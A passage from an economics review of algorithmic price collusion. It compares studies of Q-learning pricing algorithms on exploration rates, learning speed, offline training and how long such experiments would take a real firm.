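Whether fading exploration is profitable probably depends on how fast it fades. At the rate Calvano and colleagues used in their main 2020 experiments, a seller would choose 92% of its prices at random over these 40,000 periods, which would almost certainly be unprofitable. But this market has only 49 Q-values per seller, so exploration could fade faster. If ε faded as e^(−0.001t), a seller would make about 1,000 random trials, or 20 per Q-value. It would price at random in 2.5% of periods, compared with 28% under a constant ε of 0.278, and a firm might well prefer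 that. To find out, the researchers would have to add such schedules to the firms' options.

### How far the two results conflict

| | Conjeaud | *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* |
|---|---|---|
| What firms choose | ε, from 0 to 1 | ε, from 0 to 0.5, plus α and δ |
| What sellers remember | Nothing | The rival's last price |
| Which profits count | The long-run average | The average over all 40,000 periods |
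| Starting Q-values | Random | Average profit against a random rival |
| Demand in the pricing simulations | Logit | The cheaper seller serves everyone |
| Equilibria found in simulations | No exploration, or too much | One, with ε = 0.278 |

The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, firms that choose their settings independently earn more than the competitive profit but less than they could by coordinating. The results differ mainly on whether steady high prices can last when firms choose their own settings. In Conjeaud's equilibrium, two sellers that never explore can keep such prices, whereas the other paper's only equilibrium is noisy.

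The papers differ in too many ways to say which assumption is responsible, but the choice of which profits count clearly matters. An appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* evaluated each firm only by the pricing rule it had learned by the end. Profits lost while exploring then didn't count, and the equilibrium moved to ε = 0.44 and δ = 0.99. Conjeaud's long-run average lies between these two objectives because it ignores early losses but still counts losses from continued exploration.

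The paper interprets highly collusive prices as a sign that designers coordinated their settings, and it proposes a test on that basis. Two sellers pass if their prices are noisy, similar to each other and close to the bottom of the price range. Failing the test would be unreliable evidence of an agreement. Firms in Conjeaud's model can reach steady high prices by choosing ε independently, and a seller that always charged the competitive price would fail because its price did not vary.

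### When it pays to learn slowly

In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two sellers choose only how fast their pricing algorithms learn. Each seller starts with some probability of charging a high price, and its algorithm continually adjusts that probability in whichever direction raises current profit, without any exploration. The low price is dominant, so both sellers always end up charging it, but they care about the discounted profits they earn along the way.

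In one example, each seller earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and its rival loses 3. Switching to the low price gains a seller 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low. So when one seller lowers its price sooner, its rival gains more from lowering its own and does so sooner too, which shortens the profitable phase.

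When the starting probability is 90% and a firm's rival learns at a speed of 1, the firm's best reply is a speed of about 0.91. In equilibrium, both firms choose a speed of about 0.48. More patient firms choose even slower speeds.

Slow learning helps a firm only in some markets. If undercutting gains at least as much against a high-priced rival as against a low-priced one, each firm always wants to learn faster. The investment game meets this condition, since a player gains 2 − g by keeping the money whatever the other player does. This fits Conjeaud's finding that the player who learns sooner to keep its money has the advantage.

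In the two-price market, undercutting gains more against a low-priced rival, so a faster seller does speed up its rival. But when the rival follows, the faster seller loses too little profit to make learning slowly worthwhile. According to Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' formula for firms that don't discount the future, if two firms learn equally fast, either would gain by learning slightly faster, from any common starting point.

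When slow learning is profitable, firms choose settings that delay the competitive price. An audit that checked only final prices would miss this delay, because the algorithms eventually reach that price.

### Training offline and competing live

A firm can avoid the cost of live exploration by training its algorithm in a simulation first. It then chooses among trained pricing rules as well as settings. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* evaluates algorithms in a game of this kind. Choosing a rule is difficult because a firm doesn't know which one its rival will use.

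Asker and colleagues' re-matching experiment simulates this situation. The sellers explored at random offline, with ε declining over time, but stopped once they met their new rivals. The table shows average prices over the first 10,000 live periods for sellers that kept learning, including pairs that switched to a different updating rule after training.

| Updating rule in training | Updating rule when live | Same demand as in training | Different demand |
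|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | Asynchronous | 6.29 | 4.76 |
| Asynchronous | Synchronous | 4.71 | 4.62 |
| Synchronous | Asynchronous | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Synchronous | Synchronous | 3.66 | 3.94 |

Live competition weakened the effect of the updating rule. Offline, asynchronous sellers charged 5.2 more than synchronous ones. When sellers kept their rules in live competition, the gap was 2.6 with the same demand and 0.8 with different demand. Sellers trained asynchronously still charged more than those trained synchronously when both used the same rule live.

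Prices also didn't settle in any live setting, as at least one seller's price kept cycling until the end of the 10,000 periods. At one price every 30 seconds, that is only three and a half days, so the experiment shows what happens soon after launch but not whether the sellers would eventually return to the prices they charged in training.

### Exploration no firm would pay for

In the standard logit market, for example, a seller that prices at random from the 2020 price list while its rival stays at the competitive price earns about 0.177 per period instead of 0.223. This live exploration lowers its profit by a fifth and raises its rival's by about a third, to 0.302. Two sellers that both price at random from this list earn more than the competitive profit, so long exploration is far more attractive to a firm that can count on its rival to explore too.

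The next table gives estimates of how long different experiments would take a real firm. The estimates include only the periods in which a seller picks a price at random, and these periods are spread over a much longer time.

| Experiment | Random trials per seller | At one price every 30 seconds | At one price a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues' sellers with memory (2020) | 250,000 | 87 days | 685 years |
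| Asker and colleagues' offline training | 100,000 | 35 days | 274 years |
| Asker and colleagues' optimistic sellers with the most random trials | 4,400 | 37 hours | 12 years |
| Calvano and colleagues' memoryless sellers (2023) | 2,500 | 21 hours | 7 years |

Asker and colleagues find it implausible that a firm would let an algorithm set prices unsupervised for a million periods, or about a year at one price every 30 seconds. Q-learners develop punishment schemes over hundreds of thousands of random trials, so these schemes are unlikely to arise from live learning alone. Firms could train the algorithms offline, but the high prices often fall when an algorithm faces a different opponent from the one it trained against.

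Some competitive results also rely on expensive exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold can require random choices in two periods out of three. The memoryless sellers in the last row of the table ended up pricing close to cost, but only a firm that reprices very often could run that many trials. With a very small constant ε, as in Douglas and colleagues' theorem, exploration costs little in each period, but prices may take a very long time to become competitive.

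High prices that come from too little exploration don't have this problem. Sellers that stop experimenting early can lock in a high price, and those that fit a demand line to their own sales can drift up to a high price after only a few trial prices. A firm that cuts back on exploration to save money makes locking in a high price more likely, even if it doesn't intend to collude.
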